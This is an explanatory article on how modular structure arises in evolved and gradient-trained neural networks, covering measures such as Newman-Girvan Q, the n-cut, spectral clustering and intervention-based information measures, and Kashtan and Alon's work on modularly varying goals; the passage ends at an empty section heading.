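# How modular structure arises in trained and evolved neural networks

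## What a module is, and why a search might not produce one

A neural network is modular if its units fall into groups, and units interact strongly within their own group but only weakly with the rest of the network. Some networks are modular, but others are not, including many whose task a person would easily split into parts. Biologists care about modularity because they want to know how evolution made organisms modular. Computer scientists care because modular systems are easier to understand and repair.

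An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. It then passes the result on to other units. The first units hold the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last ones give the answer. A weight can be positive or negative, and a weight of zero is the same as no connection. Once the units are in place, the weights determine what the network computes.

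These weights are found by a search, either evolution or gradient descent. In evolution, the experimenter starts with a population of random networks, scores each on the task, and replaces the worst with mutated copies of the best. A mutation is a random change to a weight or to the wiring, and sometimes a copy also mixes the weights of two parents. A run might keep the best 20 networks out of 100 in every generation. Gradient descent usually works on a single network. It calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Gradient descent produced nearly all of today's AI systems, but much of the early work on the origins of modularity used evolution because its goal was to explain modularity in organisms. Both methods respond to a score, which normally measures only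 the network's output. The score doesn't include the layout of the wiring unless someone adds a term for it.

### Structure and function

*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) describes typical modules as specialised, largely autonomous parts that exchange information only when necessary. Engineers can improve such a part, or reuse it in another machine, without redesigning everything around it. Organisms are also modular at many scales, from proteins to organs. In the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, lactose and DNA damage act on two different sets of genes, which have little effect on each other.

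The word "interact" in the definition can refer to two different things. Structural modularity concerns which units connect to which, and how strongly. Functional modularity concerns what each part does. The usual test for functional modularity is double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain injuries. In a double dissociation, damage to part A impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to part B does the reverse.

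Modular wiring doesn't guarantee a division of labour. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested the relationship in networks whose wiring they controlled exactly. Each network had two groups of 25 units, densely connected inside, and each group received its own image of a handwritten digit. To solve the task, a group had to recognise its own digit but needed to know only whether the other group's digit was odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were present. They scored the wiring by *Q*, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected by chance. In this design *Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*), which is at most 0.5 and is still 0.4 when one in nine of the possible connections between the groups is present.

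A network with *Q* above 0.4 counts as very modular, but Béna and Goodman found that the two groups had specialised only weakly at that level. This held whether they tried to read the digits off each group's activity, switched a group off, or compared activity across inputs. Specialisation rose sharply only as *Q* approached its maximum. Part of the reason may be that one in nine of the 625 possible connections between the groups is still about seventy connections, which can carry far more than one bit. Signals can also travel indirectly, through several connections. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that modular wiring yields modular function only if these longer routes also follow the module boundaries.

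Strict boundaries between modules may be undesirable. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) defines modules by the information that units carry, on the grounds that distinct functions often have to share information and a hard structural division could hinder that sharing.

Conversely, two functions can be separable even when neither has its own group of units. Suppose two units have activities *a* and *b*, and one function uses the sum *a* + *b* while another uses the difference *a* − *b*. Both functions depend on both units, so switching off either unit harms both functions. But it is possible to erase the sum and leave the difference intact.

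Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for combinations of this kind in networks trained on eleven small cognitive tasks. They took two tasks with no computation in common and measured how cleanly they could disable one without the other, using an index that weighs the intended damage against the collateral damage. In networks built with one common type of unit (tanh), disabling the apparently specialised units scored 0.00. Disabling combinations of units scored 0.37 when the combinations were limited to those a pure rotation of the activity could reach, and 0.47 when the limits were somewhat looser. In networks with another type of unit (softplus), disabling the units themselves scored 0.59. The tanh networks therefore also separate the two tasks, though somewhat less cleanly than the softplus networks, and examining only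 groups of units would have missed this.

### Why tangles are the usual result

Simulated evolution mostly did not produce modules, even on problems that split into parts, although organisms and machines are modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports that evolved neural networks, hardware and software usually work but are hard to understand and can't be divided into subsystems. Even a population that starts with a modular solution soon evolves away from it. Something in nature must differ from these simulations. One of several possible explanations, proposed by Kashtan and Alon, is that goals in nature keep changing while their subgoals stay the same.

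Why should a search drift into a tangle? One reason is sheer numbers. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, worked with a model in which the counting is easy. Inputs pass through one layer of connections to some middle units, then through a second layer to the outputs, with nothing but multiplication and addition on the way. Let the goal be for each output to copy its own input. With two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the obvious solution is a pair of separate wires. Here is another one, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the middle units and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the outputs:

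- *m*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂
- *m*₂ = 2*x*₂ − *x*₁
- *y*₁ = 2*m*₁ + *m*₂ = *x*₁
- *y*₂ = *m*₁ + *m*₂ = *x*₂

Each unit here connects to every unit in the next layer, and the unwanted signals cancel. For almost any four weights in the second layer, some set of four weights in the first layer will undo the mixing exactly. Four weights can therefore be chosen freely in perfect solutions generally, but only two in modular ones, so modular solutions are an infinitely small fraction of the total. A search that stops at an arbitrary perfect solution will almost always stop at a non-modular one. Friedlander and colleagues saw this in simulations where a mutation added a random number to a weight.

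The count of solutions doesn't depend on the search method, so it applies to gradient descent as well as evolution. But a search can be biased towards rare solutions, so the count alone doesn't determine what it will find. When Friedlander and colleagues used mutations that multiplied a weight by a random number, small weights tended to stay small, the cross-connections shrank until they were negligible, and evolution towards the same goal produced modular networks.

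Tangled solutions can also score better. Kashtan and colleagues give a small example in which two inputs connect directly to two outputs, and the network has to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). Each output then needs two incoming weights that add up to 1. A modular network uses 1 and 0, while a tangled one can use ½ and ½. Suppose the score includes a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 + 1 = 2 for the modular network and 4 × ¼ = 1 for the tangled one, so evolution settles on the tangled network. This depends on squaring the weights; a fixed penalty per connection would favour the modular network, which has two connections rather than four. But the problem isn't limited to one penalty function. Kashtan and colleagues argue that there are so many ways to add a link between two modules that one of them almost always raises the score, and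 a search that accepts any change that raises the score will add it.

Sometimes modular and non-modular networks can score equally well, so selection for performance favors neither. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) used a task in which a network sees eight pixels and has to report whether there is an object on both the left half and the right half. This task splits into two smaller problems and a final "and". Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and total wiring cost, and found networks with perfect scores throughout the range.

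*Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) reports a case that is harder to explain, using a well-known test problem of the same family. The study deleted every connection between modules in the 40 least modular of the networks with the highest fitness, and fitness rose in 24 of them. One network improved from 0.9472 to 0.9502 after losing a fifth of its connections. The search therefore reliably failed to find better, perfectly modular networks that were only some deletions away. The mutation rule does not explain this failure, because it was biased towards networks even sparser than these.

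The four equations above suggest how this could happen. Removing the connection from *m*₂ to *y*₁ changes the first output to 2*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, which responds strongly to an input it should ignore. Removing all four cross-connections only makes each output twice its proper size, which is a smaller total error than the single deletion causes, measured by the sum of squared errors in the overall weights. A search that tries one deletion at a time can therefore stop at the first because it makes performance worse, and never reach the better result. The arithmetic shows that this obstacle is possible, but it is a guess that it held back the 40 networks.

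### Parts that need each other

The connection from *m*₂ to *y*₁ is useful only because the other weights have exactly the values they have. Parts that are useful only in the presence of particular other parts are called co-adapted. Geneticists apply the idea to genes that work well only in certain combinations. In machine learning, reducing co-adaptation was a motive for dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units. Economists have a related argument about why firms merge when their assets are of little use apart.

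Both the modular and the tangled solutions involve co-adaptation. In the modular network, each of the two wires passes through a middle unit, and the two weights along a wire have to multiply to 1. If one is 5, the other must be ⅕, so neither is right without the other. The dependence ties together all eight weights in the tangled network, but only the two weights along each wire in the modular one. The recurring question below is whether closely fitted parts make a system more of a single whole or mark out where its modules are. The answer plausibly depends on what keeps the fitting local, and the pressures that researchers have tried (changing goals, penalties on connections, noise) are all candidates.

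Modularity matters for AI systems because it could let people inspect and correct them piece by piece. Programmers already do this with ordinary software, where they can verify or repair one component and trust the others to keep working. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) observes that people usually have to treat a neural network as one block, and methods such as component-level repair don't carry over easily. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that the more a system allows each function to be traced to a specific part, the better people can understand its causes, and recommends designing for this from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys possible uses of such understanding, including editing what a model knows, steering its behaviour and monitoring it. A more speculative hope is that a system's goals might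 sit in a separate module from its knowledge of the world, where people could check them and hold them fixed while the rest kept learning. None of this is easy in a tangled network such as the eight-weight one above, where changing any single weight would make some output respond to the wrong input.

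## Measuring modularity in a network's wiring

To measure how modular a network's wiring is, researchers treat the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by connections. They score possible divisions of the nodes into groups, search for the division with the best score, and use that score as the modularity of the whole network.

A graph with six nodes is enough to show the arithmetic. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 all connect to each other, as do nodes 4, 5 and 6, and a seventh connection joins node 3 to node 4. The natural division separates the two triangles, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and cuts only the connection between them. A useful measure should give this division a good score, and give a poor score to the division with nodes 3 and 4 swapped, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}.

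### The score Q

The simplest score would be the share of connections that lie inside groups. The natural division gets 6/7 and the swapped one only 2/7, as it should be. But a single group containing all six nodes gets 7/7, and it would win in every other network too. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, solved this by subtracting the share that would fall inside the same groups by chance:

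*Q* = Σ [ *l*ₛ/*m* − (*d*ₛ/2*m*)² ], summed over all groups *s*

- *m* is the number of connections in the network.
- *l*ₛ is the number of connections with both ends in group *s*.
- *d*ₛ is the total degree of group *s*. A node's degree is the number of connections it has.

The seven connections have fourteen ends, and *d*ₛ/2*m* is the fraction of those ends that belong to group *s*. If the ends were paired at random, the probability that both ends of a connection belonged to group *s* would be roughly that fraction squared. Subtracting this chance level gives a group containing every node a score of 1 − 1 = 0.

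In the example, each triangle has a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, half of the fourteen ends. The natural division scores 6/7 − (¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.357. The swapped groups also have a total degree of 7 each, but only two connections, 1–2 and 5–6, lie within a group, so they score 2/7 − ½ ≈ −0.214. If connections have different strengths, the formula uses sums of weights instead of counts.

Finding the best division is harder than scoring one, because the number of possible divisions grows very quickly with the size of the network. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses a common shortcut on trained networks. Every node starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two groups that raise *Q* the most when joined. In the example, it first joins nodes 1 and 2 (or, equally, 5 and 6), which raises *Q* by 0.102, and then adds the third corner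 of that triangle, which raises it by another 0.163. It does the same in the other triangle and then stops, because merging the two triangles would lower *Q* by 0.357.

Newman and Girvan tested *Q* on a karate club whose friendships an anthropologist had recorded before a dispute split the club in two. The best division into two groups scored about 0.4 and matched the actual split almost perfectly. Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong group structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. *Q* quickly became popular, and *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes it as by far the most used score of its kind.

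### Why a high Q can mean little

Networks with no planned structure can score just as well. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral considered a network of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of being connected. An arbitrary division into seven equal groups would put about 8 connections inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically puts about 36 inside each group, giving a *Q* of about 0.49, which is higher than the karate club's score.

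This problem gets worse as a network has fewer connections, so real modules are especially hard to detect in sparse graphs, as *When are networks truly modular?* points out. *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs*, by Agdur, Kamčev and Skerman (2023), collects results showing that when every node has exactly three connections and the wiring is otherwise random, the best *Q* of a large graph almost certainly lies between 0.667 and 0.79. They also proved that, even without chance fluctuations, any large and fairly sparse graph has a best *Q* of at least a constant divided by the square root of its average degree, as long as a few nodes don't hold most of the connections. Random graphs reach only about this level, so they're a sensible baseline.

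This is a serious problem for neural networks because researchers often prune them before measuring their modularity. Deleting 90% of the connections raises the expected *Q*, whatever the network computes. By contrast, two layers joined by every possible connection, all equally strong, have a *Q* of exactly zero.

The number of groups matters as well. If a network consists of *M* equal groups with no connections between them, *Q* is 1 − 1/*M*, so two perfectly separate modules score 0.5 and ten score 0.9. Kashtan and Alon used a rescaled version that corrects for such differences:

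Qm = (Q_real − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_real is the network's modularity score, and Q_rand is the average score of random networks. Q_max is the highest attainable score and the hardest of the three to determine. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) suggests either estimating an upper bound or using the largest score found among the random networks. The second option is easier, but it gives a Qm above 1 if the real network is more modular than every random one in the sample.

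The two-triangle graph is small enough to do this exactly. There are 54 ways to wire six nodes without changing any node's degree. Six of them are again two triangles with a bridge, and their best *Q* is 0.357. Another 24 have a best *Q* of 0.204, and the remaining 24 have 0.122. The average is Q_rand ≈ 0.185 and the maximum is Q_max ≈ 0.357. The two triangles therefore get a Qm of 1, because no network with these degrees can have a higher *Q*, even though 0.357 looks mediocre as a raw score. The wirings that score 0.204 get a Qm of about 0.11, so they are barely more modular than chance.

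### The n-cut and spectral clustering

The main alternative to *Q* is the normalised cut, or n-cut, which adds up how leaky the groups are:

n-cut = Σ *W*ₛ/*d*ₛ, summed over all groups *s*

*W*ₛ is the total weight of the connections that leave group *s*, and *d*ₛ is again the group's total degree, now a sum of weights. In the natural division, each triangle has a total degree of 7 and one connection leaving it, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.286. In the swapped division, five connections cross the boundary, so the n-cut is 5/7 + 5/7 ≈ 1.43. Without the denominators, the best division would often cut off a single weakly connected node. With them, cutting off node 1 gives an n-cut of 2/2 + 2/12 ≈ 1.17.

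| Division of the two-triangle graph | *Q* | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6} | −0.214 | 1.43 |
| All six nodes together | 0 | 0 |
| Every node alone | −0.173 | 6 |

As the third row shows, a single group has a perfect n-cut of 0 because no connections leave it. The number of groups *k* therefore has to be fixed in advance. This isn't necessary with *Q*, because maximizing it can also determine the number of groups.

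Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied the n-cut to image classifiers, usually with *k* = 12. They explain that if you pick a group at random, then pick one of the connection ends in it, with stronger connections more likely to be picked, the chance that the connection leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by *k*. This chance is 1/7 for the two triangles and 5/7 for the swapped groups. Their simplest networks had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 before training, so on average roughly 86% of a group's connection weight led out of it.

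No known fast method always finds the division with the lowest n-cut. Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering, which has four steps:

1. Turn the network into a graph. Each unit becomes a node, and the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight. In networks that process images with sliding filters, each filter channel becomes a node instead. Put the strengths in a matrix *A*, where *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between nodes *i* and *j*.
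2. Compute the Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *A*, where *D* has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Divide each row by the degree of its node to get the normalised Laplacian.
3. Find the *k* eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per node, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.
4. Each node now has *k* numbers, one from each eigenvector. Treat them as coordinates and group nearby nodes with *k*-means, an algorithm that places *k* centres, assigns every node to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its nodes, and repeats.

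*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) uses a property of the Laplacian *L* to explain why its eigenvectors can be used to find modules. If each node *i* is given a number *f*ᵢ, then *f*ᵀ*Lf* is the sum, over all connections, of the connection's strength times (*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)². This sum is small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. If *f* may take only two values, one for each group, then minimising the sum, with the right scaling, is the same as minimising the n-cut. That problem is hard, but allowing *f* to take any values turns it into routine linear algebra, and the solution is an eigenvector.

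For the two triangles, the first eigenvector has eigenvalue 0 and gives all nodes the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The second is (1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.205. Its signs separate the triangles, and the two ends of the bridge have the values closest to zero because each is connected to a node in the other triangle. No division into two groups can have an n-cut below this eigenvalue, and the best division has an n-cut of 0.286.

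The approximation can be far from optimal. Von Luxburg describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs with some rungs missing, where a good division cuts only two connections. A closely related version of spectral clustering always splits these ladders lengthwise, cutting more rungs the longer the ladder is. A high n-cut may therefore mean either that the network has no modules or that the algorithm missed them.

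### Comparing a network with its own shuffles

The n-cut also needs a baseline. If a few weights are large and most are close to zero, the n-cut can be low even when the large weights are in random places, because boundaries can run through the weak connections. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute clusterability, meaning a low n-cut, from relative clusterability, meaning an n-cut lower than the same weights would give if arranged randomly.

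To test whether a network is more modular than chance would produce, researchers have randomly shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and computed the n-cut of each shuffled network. A lower n-cut means a more modular network. They then count how many shuffled networks have an n-cut at least as low as the original's, and how many standard deviations separate the original from the shuffled average. If the original has a lower n-cut than all 50, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 51.

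In the example, the test places seven connections among fifteen pairs of nodes, which can be done in 6,435 ways. If we leave out any node with no connections and use the best division into two, only 105 of these wirings have an n-cut of 0.286 or less. Ninety of them are two triangles joined by one connection, and the other fifteen consist of two separate pieces. The probability of getting an n-cut this low by chance is therefore about 1.6%.

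Pruning can make a network more clusterable in absolute terms without making it more clusterable than shuffled versions of itself. Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. Pruning lowered the average n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34, but shuffled versions of the pruned networks averaged 9.33, so pruning had not arranged the remaining weights into modules.

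A stricter version of the test shuffles only the non-zero weights, which keeps the pattern of connections the same. Any remaining advantage must then come from where the strong and weak weights are. The results of both versions still depend on *k*, the number of groups. In one comparison, most of the pruned networks were more modular than all 320 of their shuffled versions when divided into 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none were when divided into 2. Filan and colleagues also sometimes got n-cuts near zero because a few units had almost detached from the rest. They discarded those networks and trained new ones, since the score didn't reflect the structure of the bulk of the network.

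### Same function, different score

Both measures depend only on a network's weights, but networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the sum) by 10 makes its output ten times larger. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then cancels the change, so the rest of the network receives the same input as before.

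For example, we can turn the two-triangle graph into a network in which signals run from lower-numbered to higher-numbered units and every weight is 1. If we then multiply the weights from units 1 and 2 into unit 3 by 10, and divide the weight from unit 3 to unit 4 by 10, the network's function doesn't change. But the n-cut of the natural division drops from 0.286 to 0.019, which makes the network seem far more modular, while *Q* falls from 0.357 to 0.217, which suggests it is less modular. *Q* falls because the first triangle now holds most of the total weight, so more of the weight would fall within modules by chance.

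Rescaling the other way moves the boundary between modules. With incoming weights of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 10, the natural division has an n-cut of 1.43, while the division into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} has an n-cut of 0.099, so unit 3 appears to belong to the other module.

One remedy is to fix the scale of the weights before measuring. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) rescales each unit's incoming weights so that their squares add up to 1. When Filan and colleagues train networks to have a low n-cut, they make the squares of each unit's incoming weights and bias add up to 2, because training could otherwise lower the n-cut just by rescaling units. Fixing the scale makes scores comparable, but the choice of scale is a convention, and fixing the outgoing weights instead could give a different score.

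Taking absolute values also erases the difference between connections that excite a unit and those that suppress it. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of *Q* that preserves this difference. It computes how much positive connections inside groups exceed chance, does the same for negative connections, and subtracts the second result from the first. It also accounts for the direction of each connection.

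None of these scores depend on the data, which is a more basic problem. The graph leaves out biases, so a unit whose bias keeps it always at zero still contributes all its connections. A good score also doesn't show what the groups do. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) therefore reports *Q* alongside measures of whether each group connects mainly to one output, responds mainly to one input, and has activity that correlates with one output more than the other. *Clustering units in neural networks* still uses *Q* but replaces the weights with a measure of how similarly two units respond to inputs or affect outputs. The choice of clusters can matter in practice. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) found that clustering units by weights or by gradients did not help with modularity across the clusters.

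### Measuring information instead

CallumMcDougall (2022), in *Selection Theorems*, a series of forum posts written with Lucius Bushnaq and a co-author named Avery, argues that a measure of modularity should be about the information that parts exchange. The natural starting point is mutual information, the number of bits that one unit's activity reveals about another's:

*I*(*B*; *C*) = Σ *P*(*b*, *c*) log₂ [ *P*(*b*, *c*) / (*P*(*b*) *P*(*c*)) ]

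The sum runs over all pairs of values *b* and *c* that units *B* and *C* can take, and the probabilities are frequencies over the training data. Suppose unit 4 in the example reacts only to whether the signal from unit 3 is above zero. If the signal is above zero for half of the inputs, the bridge carries 1 bit, and if it is above zero for nine in ten, the bridge carries 0.47 bits. Multiplying the signal by 10 doesn't change either figure, so the rescaling objection doesn't apply.

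But mutual information can link two units that never interact. For example, if a network counts the ducks in a picture and separately counts the shadows, the two counts will be correlated because ducks cast shadows.

Subtracting the information that both units share with the input doesn't show whether one unit uses the other's output, because the input determines every unit's value. Suppose *B* divides an input number by three and *C* adds *B*'s result to the original number. For an input of 12, *B* sends 4 and *C* produces 16. *C* uses *B*'s output, but *B*'s value can be calculated from the input alone, so the subtraction leaves zero bits.

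The posts therefore propose an intervention, which is to run the network on its usual data but overwrite *B* with values unrelated to the current input, and see how *C* responds. If *B* sends 7 instead of 4, *C* produces 19, which reveals the dependence. In the formula, the probability of *c* given *b* becomes the probability of *c* when someone sets *B* to *b*. Under this measure, the duck counter and the shadow counter would be separate, because overwriting one does not change the other. The tangled copying network described earlier would still be tangled, because overwriting the middle unit *m*₂ changes both outputs, even though the first output carries no information about the second input.

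The posts suggest scoring a whole network by measuring the information exchanged between the two parts in every possible two-way division, then dividing the average by the minimum. A large ratio would mean that unusually little information crosses one of the boundaries.

This measure is a sketch that had been tried only on a coin-toss thought experiment when it was proposed. It provisionally overwrites *B* with the values *B* normally takes, at their usual frequencies, but it was unclear whether those are the right values to use. This can create combinations that never occur in normal operation, such as an input of 12 with a *B* of 7, and *C*'s response to them may be a poor guide to what it usually does. It is also unclear how to handle parts that span several layers and send information both ways, or how to correct for tiny parts, which exchange little simply because they are tiny. If two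 parts exchange nothing, the proposed ratio divides by zero.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Six units can be divided into two parts in 31 ways, but 100 units can be divided in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, and each division would need its own interventions. The posts suggest estimating the average from a random sample of divisions and searching for the minimum with a substitute that takes less computation, possibly one of the old measures based on weights.

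## Goals that change by recombining the same subgoals

Most evolutionary simulations keep the same goal throughout, while organisms live in changing conditions. Kashtan and Alon thought this difference might explain why organisms are modular and evolved networks usually aren't. In their 2005 paper, *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, they tested what they called modularly varying goals, where each new goal combines the same subgoals in a different way.

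Their main experiment evolved logic circuits rather than neural networks. The circuits consisted of NAND gates, which take two bits and output 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. With enough of these gates a circuit can compute any logical function. Each circuit received four bits, X, Y, Z and W, and its goal was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Fifty runs kept this goal throughout. In another fifty, the goal alternated every 20 generations between this formula and the same one with OR in place of AND.

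With the fixed goal, 36 of the 50 runs found a perfect circuit, and normalised *Q* was 0.12, so the circuits were barely more modular than random ones. With alternating goals, all 50 runs succeeded and normalised *Q* was 0.54. These circuits had one module for X XOR Y, another for Z XOR W, and a third that combined the two results. The solutions for the two goals differed by only two connections. Kashtan and colleagues show a typical circuit from each kind of run, and the modular one has 11 gates, one more than the non-modular one.

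Kashtan and Alon also evolved small neural networks on the eight-pixel task that Clune and colleagues later used. The pixels formed a retina four wide and two high, and certain patterns on each half counted as objects. The fixed goal was to detect whether there was an object on both halves, and the varying version alternated this with detecting whether there was an object on at least one half. Normalised *Q* was 0.15 under the fixed goal and 0.35 under varying goals, a smaller difference than in the circuits.

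Kashtan and Alon found no modularity when they switched among unrelated random goals, so change by itself is not enough. The goals also had to keep changing for modularity to last. When they held a modular circuit's goal fixed, the circuit lost its modularity within tens of generations if the scoring favoured smaller circuits even slightly.

### Why switching could keep the parts separate

The first XOR outputs *a* and the second outputs *b*. Three NAND gates are enough to combine them with either "or" or "and", and changing two connections turns one version into the other. The table traces such a circuit after the goal changes from "or" to "and". The third gate always takes the outputs of the first two as its inputs.

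| | Before | One connection changed | Two connections changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs of first gate | *a*, *a* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| Inputs of second gate | *b*, *b* | *b*, *b* | *b*, *a* |
| Output of third gate | *a* or *b* | *b* | *a* and *b* |
| Correct answers for "and" | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Each change raises the score, so selection can favor them one after the other. The score also rises at each step on the way back to "or", from 8 to 12 to 16 correct answers. An XOR takes four NAND gates and an OR takes three, so the whole circuit has 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 gates, as does the modular circuit that Kashtan and colleagues show.

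Suppose some circuits in a population have this design and others are tangled. While the goal is "or", all of them may score perfectly. When it becomes "and", every score drops, and the circuits with the shortest path of score-raising mutations to the new solution soon have the most descendants. A circuit that mixes the XORs with the final step will usually need more changes, and some of those may lower its score before the rest raise it. Twenty generations later the goal switches back, and the same selection happens again. Lineages that need many mutations at each switch die out, and the population fills with circuits that are a few mutations from a solution to every goal. The XOR parts are correct under both goals, so selection preserves them throughout, and only the last few gates need to change.

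This argument doesn't rule out a tangled circuit that happens to lie two mutations from a solution to each goal. Repeated switching between the same two goals would favour that circuit just as much, but it would have no special advantage with a third goal that combined the XORs in a new way. *Facilitated Variation* studied circuits and other model systems that had evolved under varying goals, and found that small mutations at certain "trigger" positions had large effects on one module and little effect on the others. Many of the variants within reach were useful for goals related to the past ones. One would expect this from real modules, and it's hard to explain if evolution had only prepared the circuits to switch between two particular goals.

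Switching goals also made evolution faster. For logic circuits, Kashtan and colleagues report that the speedup grew roughly as *T*^0.7, where *T* is the number of generations needed to reach a fixed goal. The time needed with switching therefore grows roughly as *T*^0.3. If one goal takes a thousand times as long as another when fixed, it should take only about eight times as long with switching. Kashtan suggested in a doctoral thesis that engineers could switch goals to speed up their own searches.

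### A model with an exact solution

Simulations leave it unclear which of their many details matter, so Kashtan and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve on paper. The network is a single layer of weights, an *N* × *N* matrix **A** that turns an input vector **v** into the output **Av**. A goal consists of *k* inputs and the outputs they should produce. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix **V** and the desired outputs as the columns of **U**, the fitness is

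*F*(**A**) = *F*₀ − *ε* Σ *a*ᵢⱼ² − ‖**AV** − **U**‖²

- *F*₀ is the highest possible benefit.
- *ε* Σ *a*ᵢⱼ² is the cost of the weights. The number *ε* is small, so correct outputs matter much more than cheap weights.
- ‖**AV** − **U**‖² is the squared error, summed over all outputs and all *k* pairs.

Evolution appears as hill-climbing, in which each weight changes at a rate proportional to the slope of *F*.

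Take the goal from the earlier example, where the input (1, 1) should give the output (1, 1). Consider only the two weights into the first output, *a*₁₁ and *a*₁₂, and write *s* for their sum and *d* for their difference, *a*₁₁ − *a*₁₂. The first output equals *s*, so the error depends on *s* alone. With time measured in suitable units, the slopes work out to

d*s*/d*t* = −4(*s* − 1) − 2*εs*

d*d*/d*t* = −2*εd*

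The sum quickly reaches about 1, which satisfies the goal. Only the cost acts on the difference, which shrinks towards 0 at the very slow rate 2*ε*. Both weights end up at ½, which is the tangled solution.

Suppose a second goal requires the input (1, −1) to give the output (1, −1). The first output is now *a*₁₁ − *a*₁₂, so *s* and *d* swap roles: the difference quickly goes to 1, and the sum slowly shrinks. If the goals alternate often enough, neither quantity shrinks much before its own goal returns, and both stay close to 1. The only weights with a sum of 1 and a difference of 1 are *a*₁₁ = 1 and *a*₁₂ = 0. The same reasoning gives 0 and 1 for the second output, so the network becomes two separate connections, one from each input to its matching output. Under either goal alone, only one quantity is fixed, and the cost shrinks the other to zero, so each output mixes both inputs.

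Kashtan and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. If a fixed goal has *k* independent input-output pairs and there are more than *k* inputs, *N*, then the weights into each output have *N* − *k* directions in which only the cost changes them, at the slow rate 2*ε*. If a modular matrix **M** satisfies the goal, the best matrix approaches **MVV**⁺ as *ε* becomes very small, where **V**⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of **V**. Multiplying by **VV**⁺ removes the part of **M** that doesn't affect the outputs for the goal's inputs, which generally mixes the modules. If several goals share **M** and together contain *N* independent inputs, all the slow directions disappear and evolution converges to **M** itself.

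The modular matrix is never better than the tangled one for a single goal. In an example with three inputs, the penalty on weights lowers the modular matrix's fitness by 5*ε*, compared with 3.7*ε* for the best matrix under the fixed goal. Once the goals stop changing, the modular matrix decays into the tangled one in a time of about 1/*ε*.

In the two-input example with *ε* = 0.01, very fast switching raises the slowest rate from 0.02 under a fixed goal to 2.02, about a hundredfold. The network doesn't learn the task a hundred times faster, though. Under the fixed goal, *s* gets close to 1 almost at once, so the outputs are nearly right early on, and most of the time is spent as the weights drift toward the working solution with the smallest weights. In the circuit experiments, speed meant the number of generations until the first perfect circuit. Kashtan and colleagues compare the slow drift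 to the flat stretches of harder problems, where evolution wanders for a long time without improving. The comparison is reasonable, but the model has no such stretch before the first solution, so it explains the faster circuits only by analogy.

In the model, if two goals have no solution in common, switching between them keeps the matrix near a compromise that is poor for both. This is consistent with the failure of random goals in the circuit experiments. Some goals that aren't modular happen to share a non-modular solution, and switching then finds it quickly. So in this model, switching finds whatever structure satisfies all the goals, and modules appear only if that structure is modular.

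The goals don't need to share exactly the same modular solution. When Kashtan and colleagues alternated between goals whose modular solutions differed slightly, the matrix became modular and then moved back and forth between the two solutions. Each goal had to last long enough for the matrix to move from one solution to the other, but not so long that the matrix began drifting towards the non-modular optimum.

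### Several patterns at once, without switching

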